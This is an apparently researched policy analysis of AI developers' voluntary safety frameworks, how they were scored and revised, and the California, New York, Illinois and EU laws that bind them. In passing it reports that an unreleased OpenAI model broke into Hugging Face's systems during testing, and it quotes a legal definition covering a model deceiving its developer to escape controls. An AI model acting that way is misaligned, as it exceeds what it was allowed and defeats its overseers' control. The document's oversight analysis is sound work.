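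Amodei's description of the accord as a start is reasonable if binding rules or stronger commitments follow. The Biden administration also called the 2023 commitments a first step, and three years later the White House was again asking companies for voluntary promises. The new text contains a weaker promise about what comes next, only that "it may make sense" to turn the measures into law over time, although the companies pledged to carry them out either way. Open Magazine reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. If that happens, the minimum standards that companies write for themselves by 31 January 2027 could become the starting point for the law, so companies have a reason to set them low.

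## The Seoul commitments and the companies' safety frameworks

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen AI organisations promised to decide in advance which risks would be too great to accept. The White House commitments of 2023 had not included this promise. The organisations also agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they would assess and limit severe risks from their models. They had almost nine months to do this before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

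### What the organisations promised

Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each organisation agreed to:

- assess the severe risks of its frontier models, including before deployment;
- set thresholds at which those risks would be "intolerable" unless it reduced them;
- describe how it would keep risks below the thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached one;
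- in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds;
- assign people and resources to this work, and report publicly on it.

The publication deadline works like a rule, because anyone can check whether a framework exists by then. The requirement to set thresholds is principles-based, since each organisation chooses its own and can base them on what a model can do, estimates of risk or the safeguards in place. According to a note to the text, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but nobody has the job of assessing this.

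Organisations could change their approach as the science developed, provided they published the changes and their reasons. They also reaffirmed a list of good practices, from red-teaming to research on the world's greatest challenges. The list closely follows the eight White House commitments.

### Twenty signatories and twelve frameworks

The British government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia had also joined by 7 February 2025, just before the French summit. This brought the total to 20 organisations.

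A month after the summit, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed 12 published policies (METR, 2025). xAI's was still a draft, so at most 11 signatories met the deadline with a finished framework. The table combines METR's list with two later counts, from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* and from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, updated in early 2026).

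| Position | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework out by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| Draft out by March 2025, final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework at the latest count, in early 2026 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

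The deadline probably helped get safety frameworks written. METR's August 2024 comparison covered three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its March 2025 update added nine. The European Central Bank also got quick results on climate risk when it set a date for a limited first task. But writing a policy takes far less work than following one, and the eight signatories without a framework faced no penalty.

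Some of the eight may have thought they had no models that needed a framework, because the commitments cover only models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Magic and Naver, which are not among the leading developers either, published frameworks anyway. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues carried out their study at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four dimensions, which count equally:

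- identifying risks, including kinds that nobody has listed yet;
- analysing them, which includes stating how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it;
- treating them, with security, safeguards against misuse and safeguards against losing control of a model;
- governing the work, through named decision-makers, audits and oversight by the board.

Each framework received one of seven scores on each criterion. A score of 0 per cent meant the framework did not mention the subject, 50 per cent meant it covered the subject moderately well, and 100 per cent meant it met the highest standard. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

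| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
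| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best of every peer | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The bottom row shows what a company would score if it adopted the best text any of the 12 had written on each criterion. For example, if one company scores 60 and 0 on two criteria and another scores 0 and 60, both average 30, but a company that copied the better text on each would average 60. Across all 65 criteria, this method gives 54 per cent, three times the median.

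No framework set out a process for finding new kinds of risk, and none expressed acceptable risk as a combination of severity and probability. Most defined danger in phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6 per cent. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero on having a senior executive in charge of risk.

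### What the scores can and cannot measure

The study grades companies' written policies rather than their conduct. A company would score well for a detailed policy it ignored and badly for a vague one, even if its staff were careful. The study also checks whether a framework includes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a developer could earn points for a numerical threshold set so high that no dangerous model would reach it.

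The benchmark is deliberately demanding. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational. The scorers had to judge whether a company had addressed a subject "partially" (25 per cent) or "moderately" (50 per cent). SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. The study discloses this and publishes the reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether the scorers were generous to G42.

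Other raters rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, while SaferAI put them almost level, partly because SaferAI ignored the companies' research and reports on individual models. But raters broadly agree about the frameworks' main weaknesses. In December 2025 the *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, found the frameworks of xAI and Meta limited in scope, measurability and independent oversight. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but said these had "weak teeth". Some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

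The Seoul text is a fairer standard than aviation because the companies chose to sign it. They agreed to explain how they set their thresholds and to take advice from trusted outsiders. Stelling and colleagues found no framework that documented a process for setting acceptable levels of risk, and almost every company scored zero on seeking outside guidance on those levels. The companies also agreed not to proceed if they could not control a severe risk. On that point, the best four frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI) scored 50 per cent, and most of the others scored 25 per cent or less. SaferAI's criteria are more demanding than the Seoul text, so a low score does not prove that a company broke a promise, but most of the frameworks still fall short of what the companies agreed to write.

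### What a threshold clause leaves open

One of the more precise thresholds appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July. It concerns models that can automate AI research. Anthropic would consider the threshold met in either of two cases:

1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
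2. AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

For the second case, Anthropic has to observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in AI's overall capabilities, compared with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling and that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

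A doubled rate means two years' normal progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain from more computing power and better algorithms, a doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Even with a threshold this detailed, an outsider could not tell whether a model had met it.

| Element | In the clause | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | "AI aggregate capabilities" | A named index and a published baseline |
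| Test | Automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling | A method for separating its effect from that of more staff or computing power |
| Date | No set period over which to measure the rate | A fixed period, and a day for publishing the result |
| Decision-maker | Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer | An examiner with the same data and no stake in the answer |

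The choice of measurement period alone can decide whether the threshold is met. For example, if an index never rose faster than 10 points a year before AI did much research, the threshold is 20 points a year. Suppose the index then gains 9 points in six months, 6 of them in the last three. Its annual rate is 18 points measured over the full six months, which is too slow to meet the threshold, but 24 points measured over the last three, which meets it if automation is the likely cause.

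A version that outsiders could apply might read: "By 31 July each year, examiner E will publish the rise in index I over the 12 months to 30 June. The threshold is met if the rise is 20 points or more, unless E finds that extra staff and computing power account for at least half of it." The index may stop measuring progress once models get nearly every question right, and the examiner would still have to judge what caused the rise. But outsiders would know who would make that judgment and when to expect it.

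The lack of an outside decision-maker is the most serious of the four gaps. Anthropic must commission an outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information. But Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, so if it wrongly decides that one is not, no review is required. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, has also been able to request a review, which partly closes the gap.

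Anthropic revised the definition in this clause in April 2026 and again in July, when it wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI's equivalent is more numerical. As Stelling and colleagues quote it, a model crosses the threshold if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps that up for several months. To apply this test, someone would still have to decide what counts as a generation.

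### How the frameworks changed

Four of the five leading developers' revisions include clear changes of wording:

| Company and versions | Earlier text | Later text | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 and February 2026 | A commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Safeguards for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone | A company that paused alone could leave less careful rivals to set the pace |
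| OpenAI, December 2023 and April 2025 | No release of a model above "medium" risk | Release of "high" risk models, with safeguards | Two clear thresholds tied to specific duties |
| Google DeepMind, versions 2.0 and 3.0 | AI research speeding up "e.g. 2x" from its 2020–2024 rate | AI research "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | No clear justification |
| xAI, February and August 2025 | Notify law enforcement "immediately" | "We may notify" law enforcement | No clear justification |

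Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains the earlier promise in the first row. When Anthropic replaced the policy, it explained that the thresholds it had relied on were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected (Anthropic, 2026). For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

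Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest security standards alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model if no competitor is close behind, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which makes no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic did keep the separate Seoul promise to publish its reasons for changes.

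The same revision made some requirements firmer. Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months and publicly grade itself on a list of safety goals. If its main justification for going ahead is the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He noted that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but accepted that readers could easily have got a different impression. Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every laboratory's safety promises worthless. Calling them worthless goes too far, since Anthropic did build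 safeguards that the old policy required, but anyone who had relied on the promise to pause had reason to feel misled.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the company's changes as a clarification. "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while "critical" capability could open new ones. The update also moved the risk of mass persuasion out of the framework and into other policies. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

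Google DeepMind's revision is also less specific about who reviews decisions. Version 2.0 named three internal councils, while version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". xAI's August text replaced "would" with "may" throughout and dropped the promise to have outsiders test the company's safeguards. The internal process at either company may not have changed, but without published reasons for the revisions, outsiders cannot tell whether the commitments were weakened or the text was only tidied.

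Meta's framework commits it to stop developing a model whose risk it cannot reduce enough, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found that the framework listed examples of safeguards without specifying which ones Meta had to use. Meta was among the five developers that had published fuller frameworks by July 2026, as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached.

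Several frameworks now measure risk against what competitors do, which can weaken standards without anyone breaking a promise. If each of three developers in turn accepts 10 per cent more risk than the riskiest model on the market, an initial risk of 100 rises to 110, then 121, then 133. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, reasonably replies that a fixed threshold could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals ignore the danger. An agreed common limit would solve both problems, but no company can set one alone.

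### Policies and models on different timetables

Anthropic's first policy lasted almost 13 months. Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, the company issued five versions, though most made only small changes. Version 3.4 was still the latest in METR's *Published company policies* in November 2026. OpenAI has revised its framework far less often, keeping its second version from April 2025 until at least August 2026 while its models went from o3 to GPT-5.6-Sol.

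Anthropic's models also advanced faster than its policy for a time. The May 2025 version stayed in force for nine months, during which the company released Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6. Shortly before replacing it, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for automating research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

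A safety framework that stays the same while models improve can end up testing for the wrong things. But changing it every few weeks makes it a poor standard for judging the company, especially if the company changes it just as it starts to matter. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, and in the same month it first applied that standard to a model. Anthropic argued that the relevant threats did not depend much on theft by the few employees capable of it. This may be right, but the timing gave outsiders little chance to dispute it.

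A developer that expects to miss its own requirement can rewrite it first, and will then never appear late. Banks could not do this with BCBS 239. The Basel Committee did not change the text of its principles for 13 years, so supervisors could see that banks had fallen behind.

### Frameworks followed and broken

Documented cases are few, and most come from the companies themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four shortfalls:

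- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit.
- It replaced some of the specified tests without updating the policy.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.
- Tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy required.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses added more than minimal risk, and few companies publish lists of the requirements they have missed. But it also loosened two of those requirements. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work, and it replaced the numerical safety margin with informal estimates. Both changes may have been sensible, but a bank that missed a deadline would have needed its supervisor's agreement to extend it.

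The policy did lead companies to act. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, even though it was not certain its models needed them. Google DeepMind also tested more often and brought safeguards forward after a model reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks.

The most obvious breach was at xAI. Stelling and colleagues report that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's abilities and tests, although its framework promised to share test results. The draft framework at the time also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final version, published in August, had no such thresholds. If the draft did not bind xAI, as the company could argue, then it released the model with no binding framework, five months after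 the Seoul deadline.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August 2026 is the best example of a company following its framework even when this disrupted its work. Under the framework, a model is "critical" for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out for Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began to monitor the model's reasoning during training and testing.

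Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on its own model over cyber risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was at the critical level, the first the company had placed there. OpenAI released it that autumn as GPT-6 Astra.

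The threshold uses vague words such as "many" and "hardened", yet OpenAI acted on it before its tests were conclusive. A vague clause can therefore work if the people applying it treat doubt as a reason to stop. But OpenAI was also under scrutiny from the press and the government. Weeks earlier, a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have slowed down without that scandal. The breach also happened during pre-release testing, when frameworks that focus on release decisions offer the least protection.

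Meanwhile, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A day earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

### Whether the science is too young for firm promises

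Developers defend flexible wording by arguing that nobody yet knows how to measure the risks well. This is the general argument for starting with principles, and Anthropic's experience supports it. The company began with exact figures, such as a sixfold safety margin and a fixed share of computing power for testing, and found that research soon made specific methods obsolete. It also struggled to define its threshold for automated research.

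SaferAI's figures allow a rough test of this defence. If frameworks were vague mainly because the science is immature, even the best ones would be vague, and copying them would add little. That is partly true of risk analysis, the dimension that depends most on new methods. The median framework is 83 points short of a full score in risk analysis, and adopting every peer's best text would gain it 22 of those points, or 27 per cent. In governance, the median framework is 80 points short, and copying would gain it 55, or 69 per cent.

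The best governance texts contain little that needs new science:

- Anthropic names an officer responsible for its policy and lets staff report breaches anonymously.
- G42 has a risk committee of senior managers and promises an outside audit every year.
- OpenAI has a board committee that can review management's decisions, and its board can reverse them.
- Naver leaves final decisions to its board or its risk management committee.

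The comparison exaggerates what any one company could easily do. Taking the highest of 12 scores on each criterion also favors the scorers' most generous judgments. Companies outside the leading five had the best text on 16 of the 65 criteria, and they may promise more because they face less pressure to keep those promises. But the leading five wrote the best text on the other 49, so most of the stronger promises come from companies with a lot at stake.

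Immature science is therefore a good reason to leave some tests and thresholds open, but not to omit who decides, when they must report and who checks them. It also cannot explain why Google DeepMind removed the names of its review councils, or why xAI changed "would" to "may".

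## Laws that hold AI companies to their own frameworks

Since 1 January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. A similar law in New York takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will add a yearly independent audit in 2028. In the EU, developers of the most capable models must by law assess and reduce severe risks, and most of the leading ones have signed a code of practice that requires a framework. Most AI risk management was still voluntary in February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

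The three American laws require a company to publish its framework and follow it. This is a considerable change from the promises companies made in Seoul, which nobody could enforce, but each company still decides what its framework promises.

### Making firms plan

Governments usually regulate a danger by prescribing a method, such as a type of filter, or by limiting the result, such as the amount of pollution a factory may release. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described another option in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), in which the government makes each firm study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and keep records. American meat and seafood processors, for example, must find the steps at which food could become unsafe, set a limit for each one, such as a minimum cooking temperature, check that it is met and correct any failure.

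Coglianese and Lazer argued that this approach suits industries where firms differ too much for one method to fit them all and the government cannot easily measure results. Frontier AI arguably meets both conditions. Developers use different models and safeguards, and an inspector can learn very little from a year without a catastrophe about how likely one was. But a firm's own plan may not serve the public interest, so the government still has to decide how much to specify and how closely to check.

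Some evidence suggests that compulsory planning works. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared about 31,000 American manufacturing plants and found that those in states requiring pollution prevention plans cut their toxic releases by more than plants elsewhere. The chemical industry's voluntary code, Responsible Care, had no such effect on emissions. States that pass planning laws may also press polluters in other ways, however, so the laws may not explain the whole difference between states.

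One of those states, Massachusetts, requires large users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less and have a certified planner approve it. A factory does not have to carry out its plan, so it risks nothing by including an ambitious idea. The AI laws, by contrast, bind a developer to its plan, and none of the three states requires an outsider to approve the plan first.

### California's SB 53

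SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American state law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines as those that, together with affiliated companies, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

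Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer's framework must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights and the company's internal governance. They also include risks from the company's own use of its models, which many voluntary frameworks had treated as secondary to release decisions. The company must then:

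- publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played, no later than the day it releases a new frontier model;
- review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company specifies;
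- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework.

Several of these duties work like rules, because anyone can check whether a risk summary was out by release day. BCBS 239 gave banks no such public milestones. But principles still govern what the documents contain, because the law does not set a maximum level of risk or name a test that a model must pass. For example, a framework must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, but saying that it uses them "where appropriate" might be enough.

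Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is (Business and Professions Code section 22757.15). The law does not create an inspectorate to visit developers, so the attorney general would probably need help from inside the company to discover that a team had skipped a test. The law therefore protects employees who report dangers or violations, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel.

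Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. One version required yearly independent audits from 2030, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Legislators first removed the audits, then replaced a requirement to describe testing procedures "in specific detail" with a looser duty to describe an approach. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that these changes followed lobbying by the technology industry.

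### New York's RAISE Act

New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and lists the same ten subjects. Its wording is slightly firmer because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

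The greater difference is that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will administer the Act. The office can write rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements, and large developers pay its costs. A developer also needs the office's agreement to report internal risks on an alternative schedule, whereas in California it only has to notify the state of the schedule it has chosen.

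A large developer must file a disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement names the developer's owners and contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years. The office can charge $1,000 for each day that the statement is missing or remains false, but it cannot charge a daily penalty for a missing framework. If a developer has no framework or breaks the one it has, the attorney general has to go to court, where the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

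The daily penalty therefore applies to the easiest task, filing contact details. A company that did this a year late would owe $365,000, but if it took a year to write its framework, it would owe nothing until the attorney general sued and won.

### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois adopted the same basic duties in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The requirements for disclosure statements and 72-hour incident reports take effect in January 2027, and those for the framework and the audit take effect a year later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the act the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers.

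The Act regulates the audit much more closely than the White House accord of September 2026 does:

1. The auditor must have experience with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The company must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may insist that the auditor reads sensitive papers on its premises and takes no copies.
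3. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", explains any material deviation and assesses the company's internal controls in detail.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

Voluntary audits rarely come with such terms, and the results should be useful to outsiders. But the auditor tests whether a company follows its framework, not whether the framework is good enough. If the company promises that "senior staff will review test results before release", the auditor can check the meeting minutes. The company would pass even if the tests were poor, as long as senior staff reviewed the results. Auditors of Responsible Care had the same problem with chemical companies that set themselves easy targets.

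The Act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit report. A company must "annually retain" an auditor, but the 30 days for publication start only when it receives the report. The first audit will have little to examine, because the duty to follow a framework begins on the same day as the duty to hire the auditor. A useful finding about working practice is unlikely before 2029.

Illinois's maximum penalties match New York's. The version of the bill the General Assembly considered before final passage also listed failure to have an audit as a violation.

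### The EU's duties and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, whatever their own frameworks say. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's duties but not those of the three states.

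The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require changes. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

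The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Stelling and colleagues note that it requires signatories to give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

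The safety chapter places more requirements on frameworks than the state laws do. For each systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and explain why the risk at each tier is acceptable or not. It must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, the signatory must give the AI Office a report on it. It must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find anyone qualified. Deadlines for a first report of a serious incident range from two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

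The developer still sets its own tiers and decides what counts as acceptable. But a regulator receives the reasoning, can question it and can act if the answer is poor. This is closer to how the European Central Bank supervised banks' work on climate risk than to anything in the American laws.

### The four laws and the lessons from banks

Banks made faster progress when a supervisor asked for a specific piece of work by a set date, checked it and penalised delay. The table compares the laws on those points.

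| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific minimum | Ten subjects, with no required level of safety | The same ten "in detail"; a state office can add rules | The same ten, with no required level of safety | Legal duty to reduce risk; the code requires measurable tiers, which the developer sets |
| Dates | Framework since January 2026; summaries at each release | Framework from January 2027; summaries at each release | Framework and audit from January 2028; no date for finishing the audit | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026; report before each release |
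| Independent assessor | None required | None required, though a state office receives reports | Yearly auditor, hired by the company | AI Office; outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions |
| Penalty for delay | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for the disclosure statement only | The same as New York | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; the fine can reflect how long the breach lasted |

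The EU has the strongest combination on paper. The American penalties are very small for the companies concerned. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a first fine of $1 million is 0.005 per cent of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be about $600 million. American regulators fined Citibank $400 million in 2020, but its data problems continued for years.

Even a small fine may matter, because a court finding that a company broke its own safety promises could influence customers, insurers, other regulators and anyone suing over an accident. The finding would also give the attorney general a public record to build on. But a case would have to reach court, and the company's lawyers would first dispute what the framework meant.

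### The incentive to write vague frameworks

If the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to write one that is hard to break. Suppose a framework makes 20 specific promises about each release, and the company has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing each one. It will miss at least one in 64 per cent of releases (1 − 0.95²⁰). If it cuts the list to five promises and covers the rest with the phrase "appropriate testing", the figure falls to 23 per cent, even if its engineers do the same work.

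Stelling and colleagues found that wording such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" already limited what a regulator could verify. They add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53. A company that had written "we will pause" would be easier to sue than one that had written "we may consider pausing", so the law creates more legal risk for companies that make firmer commitments.

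Higher fines alone would not solve this problem, because they would give companies more reason to keep their promises but also to make fewer of them. If the law set minimum duties, a company could not avoid them by leaving them out of its framework.

California relies mainly on publicity to prevent vague drafting. A framework that skips one of the ten required subjects does not comply, and customers, journalists and researchers can compare those that cover all ten. A company that weakens its framework must explain why, which Google DeepMind and xAI had not clearly done when they loosened theirs in 2025. However, the company has up to 30 days after the change to publish its explanation. A developer could drop a test on 1 March, release a model on 5 March and publish the new text and its reasons on 31 March. SB 53 does not specify which version binds the company in the meantime.

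California could still ask companies for more detailed frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats the level of detail as one of the choices the state has yet to settle as it implements SB 53. The report presents the law largely as a way to gather evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own practices and the government verifying their claims. On that view, a vague framework gives officials little to verify and little to learn from.

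New York is better placed because its office could issue a rule defining "in detail", for example by requiring each threshold to come with a named test and a result that would cross it. In Illinois, an auditor who reads internal records may embarrass a company whose framework leaves out much of what its staff do, but has no duty to demand a better text. The EU offers the firmest protection, because a signatory with a vague framework has not met the code, and a company that never signed still has to assess and reduce its risks.

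### What has happened under the laws so far

SB 53 led at least one company to separate its legal promises from its voluntary ones. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further. This is a sensible response to the incentive just described, because the company can still announce aims it is not sure of meeting. But readers now have to check which document contains a promise. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause unilaterally. That pledge was in the voluntary policy, which the state probably could not enforce as a framework.

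In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as "high". The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

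Both readings may be in good faith, as they were when banks and supervisors disagreed about the scope of BCBS 239. But a bank's supervisor can settle such a disagreement by telling the bank what it expects, whereas in California the company interprets its own framework unless the attorney general takes it to court.

The law also missed the most alarming event of its first year, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. SB 53 did not cover the hack, and the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called that a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The three state laws define a critical safety incident in almost the same words, as any of the following:

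- access to or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident with more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

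A break-in that hurts nobody and costs far less than $1 billion can meet only the last definition, and only if the model deceived its own developer. New York and Illinois have kept this wording, so their laws would probably not cover a similar hack, although New York's office could require more reports. The duty to follow a framework is broader than the duty to report incidents. OpenAI's framework had to cover risks from internal use, and the attorney general could ask whether the company followed it during the tests, even if the hack was not a reportable incident.

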